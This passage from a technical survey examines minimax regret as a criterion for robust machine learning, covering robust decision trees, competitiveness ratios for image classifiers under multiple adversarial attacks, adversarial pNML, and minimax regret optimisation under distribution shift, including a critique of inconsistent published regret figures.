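The datasets range in size from 351 radar readings to 70,000 images. The next table gives averages over all 20 datasets and the result on Fashion-MNIST. The last two rows come from a follow-up paper, *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests* (Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk, 2024).

| Method | Worst-case accuracy | Maximum regret | Maximum regret on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
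| CART | 0.535 | 0.237 | 0.427 |
| RIGDT-h | 0.653 | 0.174 | 0.337 |
| GROOT | 0.718 | 0.158 | 0.292 |
| FPRDT | 0.765 | 0.155 | 0.286 |
| CoEvoRDT | 0.767 | 0.131 | 0.238 |
| Best of ten CoEvoRDT runs | 0.776 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| ICoEvoRDT | **0.779** | **0.113** | **0.201** |

Among the first five methods, CoEvoRDT has the lowest maximum regret on every dataset and the highest worst-case accuracy on 13. FPRDT has the highest worst-case accuracy on the other seven, so on those the best tree depends on the criterion. The clearest example is a set of diabetes records, where FPRDT has a worst-case accuracy of 0.648 and CoEvoRDT 0.617, but FPRDT's maximum regret is 0.117 and CoEvoRDT's is 0.096. CoEvoRDT's lead on regret is 0.073 on CIFAR-10 images of planes and dogs but only 0.004 on spam emails.

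CoEvoRDT should have some advantage on regret, since the other methods do not optimize for it. More surprisingly, it roughly matches FPRDT on worst-case accuracy, which FPRDT was designed to raise. Adding FPRDT's trees to the starting population raises CoEvoRDT's average worst-case accuracy to 0.772 and leaves its maximum regret almost unchanged, at 0.130.

CoEvoRDT takes longer to train than FPRDT, but not prohibitively long. Training took 727 seconds in total across the 20 datasets, compared with 246 for FPRDT. On Fashion-MNIST, it took 79 seconds, compared with 19 for FPRDT.

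ICoEvoRDT runs ten copies of the algorithm, called islands, each on its own random sample of the training data. The islands form a ring, and every 40 generations each one passes copies of its best trees and perturbed datasets to its two neighbours. This design lowers the average maximum regret from 0.131 to 0.113. The best of ten separate runs reaches 0.122, so about half of the improvement comes from having ten attempts.

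A forest can also be built by taking one tree from each island and having the trees vote on the label. The forests have an average maximum regret of 0.082, compared with 0.146 for PRAdaBoost, a method that combines many FPRDT trees. Training the forests took 6,845 seconds in total, or 792 with ten processes in parallel. Regret is still measured against a single CART tree, so these figures don't show how far a forest falls short of the best possible forest.

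Each tree's vote is weighted by the tree's probability in a mixed Nash equilibrium. This works better than equal voting, which gives a maximum regret of 0.098, but the equilibrium's guarantee doesn't apply to voting. If trees X and Y voted with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, Y would win every disagreement, so the maximum regret would be Y's 0.20. Choosing one of the trees at random with those probabilities would give 0.133.

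### Choosing the attack budget

Żychowski and colleagues prefer regret partly because they consider it less sensitive to the choice of ε. Other researchers have kept worst-case accuracy and chosen ε more carefully.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, set the perturbation budget ε separately for each dataset. They attack an ordinary random forest and adjust ε until the forest's accuracy falls by about a tenth of its original value. Then they train robust trees and measure their worst-case accuracy exactly at that budget. Deeper forests generally lost accuracy under smaller perturbations on the larger or more complex datasets, so the chosen budget depends partly on the forest used to find it.

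The ROCT paper uses an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy of any classifier. It pairs examples with different labels that an attacker could make identical, using each example at most once. Any classifier must fail on at least one member of each pair. If 100 examples contain 20 such pairs, no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 0.80, and a tree that scores 0.78 is close to the limit. Like excess adversarial risk, the distance from this limit shows how much of a poor result was avoidable but cannot change the ranking of the trees.

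### Regrets that are too low

Readers can check the published accuracies and regrets against each other. With two classes, a tree that always predicts the more common label is right at least half the time under any perturbation, so the benchmark is never below 0.5. By the inequality derived earlier, a tree's maximum regret is therefore at least 0.5 minus its worst-case accuracy.

There is also a stricter bound. Swapping all the labels in a tree's leaves turns every wrong answer into a right one. If a perturbation cuts a tree's accuracy to $W$, the swapped tree has an accuracy of $1-W$ on the same data, so

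$$\mathrm{MR}(h)\ge(1-W)-W=1-2W.$$

On five of the 18 two-class datasets, the figures for CART break at least one of these bounds:

| Dataset | Worst-case accuracy | 0.5 − W | 1 − 2W | Reported maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar readings (ionos) | 0.310 | 0.190 | 0.380 | 0.094 |
| Breast cancer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.103 |
| Spam | 0.302 | 0.198 | 0.396 | 0.097 |
| Human activity (har1v2) | 0.232 | 0.268 | 0.536 | 0.105 |
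| CIFAR-10, deer and ships | 0.256 | 0.244 | 0.488 | 0.408 |

A weak benchmark could explain the last row, because CART might fail to find the swapped tree, but it cannot explain the other four rows. Even CART correctly classifies at least half of the examples it is fitted to, since each leaf predicts the majority label of its examples. The other methods' figures for single trees satisfy both bounds.

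The most likely explanation is that the two columns use different attacks. In the 2024 paper, Żychowski and colleagues say they calculated worst-case accuracy exactly, which means finding the worst perturbation of each example. They estimated maximum regret from 100,000 random perturbations of the whole dataset. The radar figures fit this explanation. A regret of 0.094 against a benchmark of at least 0.5 means that CART's accuracy was at least 0.406 in every draw, so no draw came close to the accuracy of 0.310 that a real attacker could force. The 2023 paper has the same accuracy figures, so it probably has the same mismatch.

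The two columns may also describe different trees. Guo and colleagues had already tested CART, RIGDT-h, GROOT and FPRDT on 14 of the same datasets with the same stated budgets. Of the 56 accuracies they reported, 45 agree with the later tables to within 0.001. Their figures are averages over 25 random divisions of the data, so a new experiment would be unlikely to match them so closely. If the accuracies came from the earlier paper and the regrets from newly trained trees, the bounds would not have to hold. One of the exceptions makes the problem worse, since Guo and colleagues found a worst-case accuracy of 0.0006 for ordinary trees on spam, where the later tables have 0.302.

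The maximum regrets reported for random forests match those for single CART trees to three decimal places on all 20 datasets, although the two methods' worst-case accuracies are very different. The regret column was probably copied from one table to the other, so it is not reliable evidence about random forests.

### What random perturbations can miss

Random draws are a poor way to find a worst case that requires many examples to change together. Suppose a tree classifies 100 examples by a single threshold, and a random perturbation has a one in ten chance of pushing each of them to the wrong side. A typical draw causes 10 errors, and the worst of 100,000 draws causes about 25. An attacker can push all 100 across at once. The tree then misclassifies every example, while the same tree with its labels swapped classifies them all correctly, so the true maximum regret is 1. The random search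 would estimate it at about 0.25 or less.

The problem gets worse as datasets grow. If each draw perturbs the examples independently, a tree's accuracy in a draw is an average of $n$ independent results. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs from its mean by more than $t$ is at most

$$2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 14,000 images, there is a 99 percent chance that a tree's accuracy stays within 2.5 percentage points of its mean in all 100,000 draws. With 70,000 images, the limit is 1.1 points.

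All the trees are compared with the same benchmark in a given draw, so the difference between two trees' sampled maximum regrets cannot be larger than the largest difference between their accuracies in any draw. On large datasets, this largest difference is close to the difference between their average accuracies, so the published ranking by maximum regret is nearly a ranking by average accuracy under random noise. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, CoEvoRDT's lead of 4.8 points over FPRDT implies that its trees are at least 2.6 points more accurate on average under such noise, if all 70,000 images were scored. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show how the trees compare under the perturbation that maximises regret.

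Żychowski and colleagues tested whether 100,000 draws were enough by measuring the maximum regret of 25 trees with samples of different sizes and averaging the results. The average rose only from 0.0954 with 100 draws to 0.0972 with 100,000 and 0.0973 with ten million. They conclude that the sample is large enough to compare models fairly, but state that this does not show how close the estimates are to the exact values. The average would also be stable if random draws hardly ever came near the worst case, so its stability is not evidence that the search has found the worst case.

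Using CART as the benchmark lowers the estimates further. Vos and Verwer note that greedy methods such as CART can return arbitrarily bad trees. Suppose a bank should approve applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition alone helps predict the right answer, so a method that stops when no single split helps stays at 50 percent accuracy. A tree that tests both conditions is always right. The benchmark and every regret measured against it would therefore be 0.5 too low here.

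### A stronger test

The formula with a fixed rival can be used to measure regret without random draws. Any rival tree gives a valid lower bound on maximum regret, and a computer can find the worst perturbation for that pair of trees exactly, one example at a time. The label-swapped tree alone gives a bound of $1-2W$, which is 0.38 for CART on the radar readings, four times the reported figure. Researchers who compare several methods could use each method's tree as a rival for all the others with little extra computation. For small trees, a solver like the one behind ROCT might be able to search for the strongest rival.

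*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that suggests where strong rivals might be found. The experiment takes a large collection of small trees that are all nearly as accurate as the best one, and tests them on the perturbed inputs that fool the best tree. Trees that classify much as the best tree does are also easily fooled, while some that classify quite differently remain highly accurate. A tree has large regret only if another tree stays accurate where it fails, so the most useful rivals for a given tree are probably accurate trees that often disagree with it.

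## How do image classifiers score against the best defence for each attack?

An attacker can alter a photograph by, for example, shifting each pixel's colour slightly, warping the picture or adding artificial fog. A classifier that withstands one attack may fail under another, and its accuracy alone does not show how much of the failure was avoidable. Two groups of researchers have therefore divided a classifier's accuracy under each attack by that of a network trained specially against it. Like regret, these scores compare the classifier with a benchmark for each attack, but they are ratios rather than differences, so they can rank models differently.

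### Why raw accuracies are hard to compare

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks of one standard design, ResNet-50, against eight attacks on photographs from 100 classes. At the greatest strength used for scoring, the best specialised network for each attack reached 64.7 percent accuracy under fog but 1.1 percent under an attack on the image's compressed JPEG data. An accuracy of 10 percent would therefore be poor under fog but very good under the JPEG attack. The strength settings can't be used to compare the difficulty of attacks because each attack has its own scale, with a greatest strength of 8,192 for fog and 2 for JPEG.

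An attack's difficulty also distorts measures that combine results from several attacks. Researchers often report union accuracy, which counts an image only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. Dai and colleagues, who created MultiRobustBench, point out that one very hard attack can determine this figure, just as one severe perturbation can determine worst-case accuracy.

Adjusting the strength of attacks makes raw accuracies easier to compare. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) set the strength of most of their attacks so that a reference network had an accuracy between 20 and 60 percent. The resulting accuracies still do not show what a specialised defence could have achieved.

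### Unforeseen-attack robustness

Kang and colleagues' score, UAR, compares a model $h$ with specialised networks at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ of an attack $A$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(h,A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Adversarial training accuracy (ATA) is the highest accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at that strength. Kang and colleagues published these values, so other researchers can calculate UAR with six tests and no extra training. mUAR is the average UAR over six attacks that the defender should not have trained against.

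An ordinary network had an mUAR of 14.0. Adversarial training with a limit on the overall size of the change raised this to 50.7. The more common method, which limits the change to each pixel value, reached 42.3. Increasing that limit from 4 to 16 raised UAR against the type of attack used in training from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. Researchers who tested only that type of attack would therefore have preferred the network that was worse against unfamiliar attacks.

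UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, so the hardest settings have little effect on the score. The six benchmarks for the JPEG attack add up to 356.2, and the one for the greatest strength is only 1.1 of that. A model that fails completely at that strength scores only about 0.3 points lower than one that matches the specialised network.

### The competitiveness ratio

MultiRobustBench divides separately for every combination of attack type and strength. Let $b(a)$ be the benchmark accuracy under attack $a$ and $p(a)$ the attack's weight. The average and worst-attack competitiveness ratios are

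$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=100\sum_a p(a)\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,a)}{b(a)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\min_a\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,a)}{b(a)}.$$

A score of 100 means that the model matches the specialised network. The average ratio is a sum of accuracies weighted by $p(a)/b(a)$. If $p(a)$ is the same for every attack, an attack with a benchmark of 20 percent counts 4.5 times as much as one with a benchmark of 90 percent. The average ratio can therefore rank models differently from average accuracy, whereas average regret always ranks them the same way.

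To estimate $b(a)$, Dai and colleagues trained three small networks (ResNet-18s) against the attack and averaged their accuracies. They kept the version of each network that did best on the test images, which makes the benchmark slightly too high. However, a larger network may beat a specialised ResNet-18, so a ratio can exceed 100.

### The stability constant

MultiRobustBench also measures how abruptly a model's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Difficulty, $s(a)$, is the error rate of the specialised networks. The stability constant is

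$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{|s(a)-s(a')|\le\alpha}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,a)-\mathrm{acc}(h,a')|}{|s(a)-s(a')|},$$

where $a$ is an attack used in training or no attack, $a'$ is any different attack in the test, and α is 3 percentage points. A constant of 2 means that accuracy changes by at most two points for each point of difficulty. Lower is better.

The published constants are hard to interpret because near-ties in difficulty can make them very large. One model has a constant of 5,823. Its accuracy cannot change by more than 100 points, so the two attacks used to calculate that constant must differ in difficulty by less than 0.02 points, or fewer than two images in 10,000. A small random change in the specialised networks' accuracy could therefore change the constant greatly. On the MultiRobustBench website, the developers advise using the constant mainly to compare defences trained against the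 same attacks.

### Results from 2023

Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. They also tested the models on unperturbed images. The attacks included limited pixel changes, colour shifts, warping, JPEG changes and changes limited by a measure of visual similarity. The table lists the top three models by each ratio.

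| Ranked by | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | MNG-AC with extra data | 88.87% | **67.76** |
| Average ratio | TRADES with synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average ratio | MNG-AC | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst-attack ratio | Variation regularisation | 72.47% | **3.30** |
| Worst-attack ratio | Perceptual adversarial training | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst-attack ratio | Manifold regularisation | 72.14% | 2.47 |

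MNG-AC picks one of three kinds of pixel-level attack at random for each training step and adds noise produced by a second network. Perceptual adversarial training uses attacks limited by visual similarity. Variation regularisation penalises differences between the outputs for two altered versions of an image, and manifold regularisation uses random perturbations instead of attacks.

Every model did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. A benchmark cannot exceed 100 percent, so a worst-attack ratio of 3.30 implies an accuracy of at most 3.3 percent, while guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent. A program that labelled every image "cat" would have a ratio of at least 10 under every attack, so it would rank first by worst-attack ratio. But its maximum regret would exceed 80 points, because it would mislabel nine in ten unperturbed images.

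The models were trained on few of these attacks. The model with the highest average ratio was trained on 16 of the 181 conditions. Warping attacks were the hardest to withstand, and no model had an average ratio above 38.48 under elastic warping. More training data usually raised the average ratio but barely improved the worst-attack ratio. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-attack ratio.

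Dai and colleagues also tried dividing each model's lowest accuracy under any one attack by the lowest benchmark. This divisor is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking by lowest accuracy. The top three models were the same as under the worst-attack ratio but in reverse order, so comparing each attack with its own benchmark changed which model came first, although all three were failing badly. The equivalent change to the average ratio left its top three in the same order.

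### When a stronger specialised defence appears

When a better specialised defence raises the benchmark for one attack, every model's ratio under that attack falls by the same proportion. The models keep the same order under that attack, but their overall order can change, as it can when a specialist joins the model class. In this invented example, the benchmark for attack 1 rises from 50 to 80 percent, while the benchmark for attack 2 stays at 50 percent.

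| Model | Accuracy, attack 1 | Accuracy, attack 2 | Benchmark for attack 1 | Average ratio | Lowest ratio | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 20% | 50% | **60** | 40 | 30 |
| Y | 25% | 34% | 50% | 59 | **50** | **25** |
| X | 40% | 20% | 80% | 45 | **40** | **40** |
| Y | 25% | 34% | 80% | **49.6** | 31 | 55 |

All three rankings reverse, although neither model has changed. Y now ranks first on average ratio because the higher benchmark gives less weight to attack 1, under which X is the better model. X now ranks first on lowest ratio and maximum regret because Y now falls furthest short of the benchmark under attack 1.

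Increases of this size are realistic. If the benchmark were the best of Zhang and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 networks under attack, replacing it with the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison would reduce every ratio under that attack by about a third. Keeping old benchmarks makes scores from different years comparable, but those scores don't show how close a model is to the best current defence.

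The 2023 revision of Kang and colleagues' paper avoids the problem by dropping the benchmark. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues instead score models by their plain average accuracy over eight attacks, which a new specialised defence cannot change. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6 percent, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training scores 13.9 percent, and DINOv2, a much larger network, scores 27.7 percent. However, these figures do not show how much better a specialised defence would have done.

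### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made training against many attacks much faster, but has not clearly raised the average competitiveness ratio. Wang and colleagues fine-tune a network against 21 attacks, using only one at each step. Their method more often selects attacks that have recently improved the network's resistance without weakening it elsewhere, but still tries those it has rarely used. On CIFAR-10, it reached an average accuracy of 51.79 percent under attack in about 2,400 seconds. PCGrad, which calculates every attack at each step and reconciles their effects, reached 52.07 percent in about 47,800 seconds.

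Wang and colleagues also report average competitiveness ratios between 51.89 and 61.87 for four network designs, all below the leading 2023 score of 67.76. With the same network design as MNG-AC, their method scored 61.05 to MNG-AC's 63.54 but used about a twelfth of the computation. They do not report worst-attack ratios, so it is unclear whether their method beats random guessing on the hardest attack.

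Resisting different types of attack at once remains difficult. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compares defences on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, under a pixel-level attack and a colour attack. A network trained only against the pixel-level attack reaches 25.5 percent accuracy under that attack. The table uses this figure and TaFD's accuracy under the colour attack as benchmarks.

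| Defence | Pixel-level attack | Colour attack | Lowest ratio | Maximum regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | **25.5%** | 2.9% | 8 | 34.5 |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 18 | 20.8 |
| TaFD | 13.6% | **37.4%** | **53** | **11.9** |

TaFD has the highest worst-case accuracy, the highest minimum ratio and the smallest maximum regret, so the criteria agree here. A defence specialised for the colour attack might exceed 37.4 percent, but TaFD would still have the smallest maximum regret of the three. TaFD relies on the fact that pixel-level attacks mostly alter fine detail, while colour attacks alter broad areas. A small classifier identifies the likely type of attack and sends the image to filters trained for that type. TaFD's accuracy under the pixel-level attack is still only about half that of the network specialised for that attack.

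Other researchers update a model as new attacks appear. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that, apart from sampling error, the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's outputs. They therefore penalise large movements in the outputs during training. This raised union accuracy by 5.48 percentage points over a sequence that included pixel-level, warping and colour attacks.

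Some defences clean the image before classifying it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 65.11 and 73.57 percent under two types of pixel-level attack that the defence had not encountered. DiffPure, an earlier cleaning method, reached 44.30 and 60.80 percent. These are raw accuracies. DiffPure is ineligible for MultiRobustBench's ratios because the benchmark accepts only defences that process an image without randomness.

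### Regret over the unknown label

Predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) also uses regret, but to label a single image. It minimises the largest regret over the image's possible labels instead of over perturbations. Its benchmark is a learner who knows the true label and chooses, from a given class, the model that best fits the training data together with the new image and its label.

Let $\hat p_y$ be the probability that this model gives to $y$ when $y$ is the true label, and $q_y$ the probability that the actual prediction gives to $y$. Regret is the difference in logarithmic loss, $\log(\hat p_y/q_y)$. The prediction with the smallest maximum regret is

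$$q_y=\frac{\hat p_y}{\sum_{y'}\hat p_{y'}},\qquad\text{with regret}\qquad \Gamma=\log\sum_{y'}\hat p_{y'}.$$

The regret is the same for every label. Any other prediction must give some label less probability, which would increase the regret if that label were correct. Suppose three labels have $\hat p$ values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by their sum, 1.8, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The regret is $\log 1.8$, or about 0.59, whichever label is correct.

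Pesso, Bibas and Feder (2021), in *Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, adapted pNML as a defence for networks that have already had adversarial training. They leave the network's parameters $w$ unchanged and alter the image $x$ instead:

1. For each possible label $y_i$, take one step that should make the label more probable: $x_i=x-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w,x,y_i))$, where $L$ is the loss and λ is the size of the step.
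2. Record the probability $p_i$ that the network gives to $y_i$ for the altered image $x_i$.
3. Divide each $p_i$ by the sum of them all, and choose the label with the highest result.

The idea is that an attacker has often already pushed the wrong label's probability close to a peak, so a further step towards that label raises its probability only slightly, while a step towards the true label may undo the attack.

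Pesso and colleagues tested the defence against several attacks, including one designed to defeat it. The table compares the lowest accuracies they measured with and without the defence. The ImageNet tests used 100 classes.

| Images | Attack budget | Original network | With adversarial pNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 89.8% | **90.4%** |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 62.7% | **66.4%** |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 16.0% | **19.0%** |
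| ImageNet | 4/255 | 42.9% | **48.6%** |

The CIFAR-10 gain is the most convincing, although accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 89.7 to 88.1 percent. The 3-point gain on ImageNet comes from only 100 images and could easily be due to chance. The 5.7-point gain excludes the attack designed for the defence, though a separate chart shows gains of up to 6.4 points under that attack at other budgets.

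These results are weak evidence for minimax regret. Dividing every $p_i$ by the same sum cannot change which label scores highest, so any gain in accuracy must come from altering the image. Pesso and colleagues found that more precise steps slightly reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, from 67.26 to 66.86 percent. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from crude steps that miss the wrong label's peak, rather than from a better approximation to the pNML benchmark.

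## How is maximum regret minimised when the data distribution shifts?

A hospital that adopts a model trained elsewhere may treat older patients or see a certain disease more often. Each patient's record looks much like those in the training data, but the mix of patients is different. Agarwal and Zhang designed minimax regret optimisation (MRO) for shifts of this kind. Their adversary can change how much each example counts but cannot alter the example itself.

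### Reweighting the training data

Suppose 90 percent of the training patients are adults and 10 percent are children, while a clinic sees equal numbers of both. Giving each child a weight of 5 and each adult a weight of 5/9 makes the training data match the clinic's mix. In general, the weight $w(z)$ of an example $z$ is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution $P_0$, so the weights average 1. Reweighting cannot supply cases that the training data lack, so if all the training patients were adults, no weighting would reproduce the clinic's mix.

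The weighted risk of a model $f$ is $R_w(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}[w(z)\,\ell(f,z)]$, where $\ell$ is the loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest risk over a set of distributions, while MRO minimises the highest regret. For a model class $F$ and a set $W$ of possible weightings, they solve

$$\text{DRO:}\quad \min_{f\in F}\max_{w\in W}R_w(f),$$

$$\text{MRO:}\quad \min_{f\in F}\max_{w\in W}\Big[R_w(f)-\min_{f'\in F}R_w(f')\Big].$$

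Nobody knows $P_0$ exactly, so in practice a weighted average over the $n$ training examples replaces each risk:

$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(z_i)\,\ell(f,z_i).$$

As in the coin example, subtracting the benchmark removes noise because the model and the benchmark both incur it. Agarwal and Zhang show how this affects the guarantees for each method when the outcome has the same mean under every weighting but different variances. The guarantee for MRO limits the risk under each weighting to that weighting's own variance plus an estimation error. The guarantee for DRO is looser because it uses the largest variance for every weighting. Both methods would predict the common mean with unlimited data, so in this example their guarantees differ more than their models.

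### Guarantees and their conditions

The general guarantee assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and change gradually with the prediction, that no weight exceeds $B$, and that $W$ is finite. Let $\mathrm{Regret}^*$ be the smallest maximum regret that any model in the class can reach. With high probability, the model $\hat f$ that MRO learns from $n$ examples satisfies, for every weighting in $W$,

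$$\mathrm{Regret}_w(\hat f)\le \mathrm{Regret}^*+O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The $O$ term omits a factor that grows with the complexity of the model class and the logarithm of the number of weightings. The full theorem is somewhat tighter, because its main error term depends on the root-mean-square weight and $B$ appears only in a term that shrinks like $1/n$. In the clinic example, the largest weight is 5, but the root-mean-square weight is only about 1.7.

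More data shrink only the second term. If every model in the class falls at least 0.2 short somewhere, MRO will too.

Agarwal and Zhang prove a faster rate for squared loss when the model class is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_w(\hat f)\le \mathrm{Regret}^*+O\!\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{Regret}^*\cdot\frac{B}{n}}+\frac{B}{n}\right).$$

If one model is close to the best under every weighting, $\mathrm{Regret}^*$ is near zero and the error shrinks like $B/n$, so a hundred times more data reduces the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold. If different weightings require very different models, the middle term dominates and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

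The fast rate is possible because regret compares two models on the same examples. As their predictions converge, the difference between their losses varies less across examples, so estimating it takes fewer examples. Raw risk lacks this advantage, and Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two weightings and $B=2$ in which the worst-case risk of DRO approaches its optimum no faster than $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$.

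### Scaled MRO

One extreme weighting can spoil the guarantee for all the others, because the error term is the largest over $W$. Scaled MRO (SMRO) divides each regret by a number $c_w$ that reflects how hard it is to estimate:

$$\min_{f\in F}\max_{w\in W}\frac{\hat R_w(f)-\min_{f'\in F}\hat R_w(f')}{c_w}.$$

For squared loss over a convex class, $c_w$ equals $B_w$, the largest weight that $w$ gives to any example. In the general case, $c_w$ is the root-mean-square weight in the training data plus $B_w/\sqrt n$.

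The benefit is clearest when one model is best under every weighting. With squared loss, the regret under $w$ is then at most of order $B_w/n$, so distributions close to the training data get a tighter guarantee than distant ones.

When no model is best everywhere, scaling also changes the method's objective. A clinic that treats only children needs a weight of 10 on each child, while a clinic with the original mix of patients needs a weight of 1 on everybody. With $c_w=B_w$, SMRO treats a regret of 0.10 at the children's clinic as equal to a regret of 0.01 at the clinic with the original mix. This makes sense as a precaution against estimation error, but it makes less sense if mistakes at the two clinics do equal harm.

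### Training as a game

Agarwal and Zhang treat the problem as a game between a learner who chooses models and an adversary who chooses weightings:

1. For each weighting, train the model with the lowest weighted loss and record that loss as the benchmark.
2. Give all weightings equal probability.
3. Train a model on the data, weighted by the average of the weightings under their current probabilities. This is the learner's best response.
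4. Calculate the model's regret under each weighting, multiply that weighting's probability by $e^{\eta\times\text{regret}}$, where η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $T$ rounds and use all $T$ models in equal shares.

Step 4 is a no-regret algorithm from online learning. Because the adversary's average regret tends to zero, the mixture of models has a maximum regret on the training data within $2B\sqrt{(\ln|W|)/T}$ of the smallest possible. If the loss and the model class are convex, averaging the models' predictions gives a single model that is at least as good as the mixture.

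The forecasting problem from earlier shows the effect of the benchmarks. Suppose half the training outcomes are 0.1, a quarter are 0 and a quarter are 1. One weighting keeps only the 0.1 outcomes, which gives $P_1$, and the other keeps only the 0s and 1s, which gives $P_2$. If the two distributions start with equal probabilities and any number is allowed as a forecast, the first best response is 0.3. Its regret is 0.04 under both distributions, so the probabilities stay equal and the forecast never changes. If the adversary used raw risks instead, they would be 0.04 and 0.29, and it would shift probability towards $P_2$. The forecast would then drift to 0.5, the best response to $P_2$ alone.

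In both versions, ordinary training with the right fixed mixture of weightings would produce the same final model. Agarwal and Zhang prove this for MRO in general, provided that the class of models is convex or that randomising between models is allowed. The result fails in their example with three functions, where minimax regret selects $f_2$ although no mixture of weightings gives $f_2$ the lowest average risk.

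The method requires a lot of computation. Agarwal and Zhang set the number of rounds to $T=n^2$ to keep the optimisation error below the statistical error, so 1,000 examples would require training a million models. About $n$ rounds are enough to match the slower $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee. Computation also grows in proportion to the number of weightings, because the method must compute a benchmark for each one and recalculate its regret in every round.

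### Why the adversary's problem is hard

Checking every weighting works for a short list but not for a large or continuous set. The DRO adversary has an easier task than one that maximises regret, because a model's risk is linear in the weights. An even mixture of two weightings gives the average of their risks, so an adversary that keeps moving towards higher risk will reach the maximum.

The benchmark risk is a concave function of the mixture weights, because one model for a mixture of two distributions cannot do better than two models that are each fitted to one of them. A fixed model's risk is linear in the weights, so its regret, which is its risk minus the benchmark risk, is convex. The regret adversary therefore has to maximise a convex function, which reaches its maximum at the edge of the permitted set and can have many local maxima there.

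In the forecasting problem, let $p$ be the share of $P_1$ in a mixture of $P_1$ and $P_2$. The regret of the forecast 0.3 is $(0.4p-0.2)^2$, which is 0.04 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and zero when $p$ is 0.5. An adversary that starts at $p=0.6$ and moves in the direction that increases regret will reach $p=1$ without checking $p=0$. Checking both ends is easy here, but if the adversary can independently give each of 50 groups a high or a low weight, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations.

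Because regret is convex in the weighting, a mixture of listed weightings can never have higher regret than the worst weighting on the list, so a guarantee for the list also covers all its mixtures.

A 2007 paper by Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed a minimax-regret classifier for unknown class frequencies. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites it as a forerunner. With two classes whose frequencies could be anything, a classifier's regret is highest when every example belongs to one class. Always predicting that class then gives no errors, so the maximum regret is the higher of the two classes' error rates, which is also the worst-case risk. Minimax regret can therefore differ from the worst-case rule only if the range of possible frequencies is narrower.

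The worst weighting can be easy to find even in a large set. If the adversary may use any weights between 0 and $B$, and the model competes with one fixed rival, the worst weighting gives weight $B$ to the share $1/B$ of examples on which the model does worst relative to the rival, and no weight to the rest. The strongest rival must still be found, as with decision trees. This method assumes the adversary can select examples by their outcomes as well as their inputs, so it does not apply when only the mix of inputs can change.

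Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the search for a rival can be intractable. Their adversary moves examples a limited average distance instead of reweighting them, and the loss is the largest of several linear functions. Deciding whether a given model's maximum regret reaches 2/3 is then NP-hard, although the matching DRO problem can be solved efficiently. They also give an approximation that never underestimates the maximum regret and overestimates it by at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the loss changes with the data and $\delta$ is the permitted average distance. The hardness result does not extend to every loss. For least-squares linear regression, Nietert and Kuhn rewrite MRO exactly as a convex problem.

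### Estimating the benchmarks during training

Zhang and colleagues study a learner that can draw fresh examples from each of $m$ distributions, such as the patients of $m$ hospitals. They rename the criterion minimax excess risk optimisation (MERO) to avoid confusion with cumulative regret. Their algorithm replaces the repeated full training runs with small steps.

The algorithm maintains one specialist model for each distribution and one shared model. In each round, it draws one example from every distribution and updates each specialist to reduce that specialist's loss. It then compares the shared model's loss on each example with the specialist's loss on the same example. It gives more weight to the distributions where the shared model's loss exceeds the specialist's by a larger margin, and updates the shared model using the current weights.

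Early in training the specialists are poor, so the estimated regrets are too low, but this error shrinks as training continues. For convex losses, Zhang and colleagues prove that the remaining error after $t$ rounds falls roughly like $\sqrt{(\log m)/t}$, about as fast as the best methods for DRO over a list of groups (group DRO).

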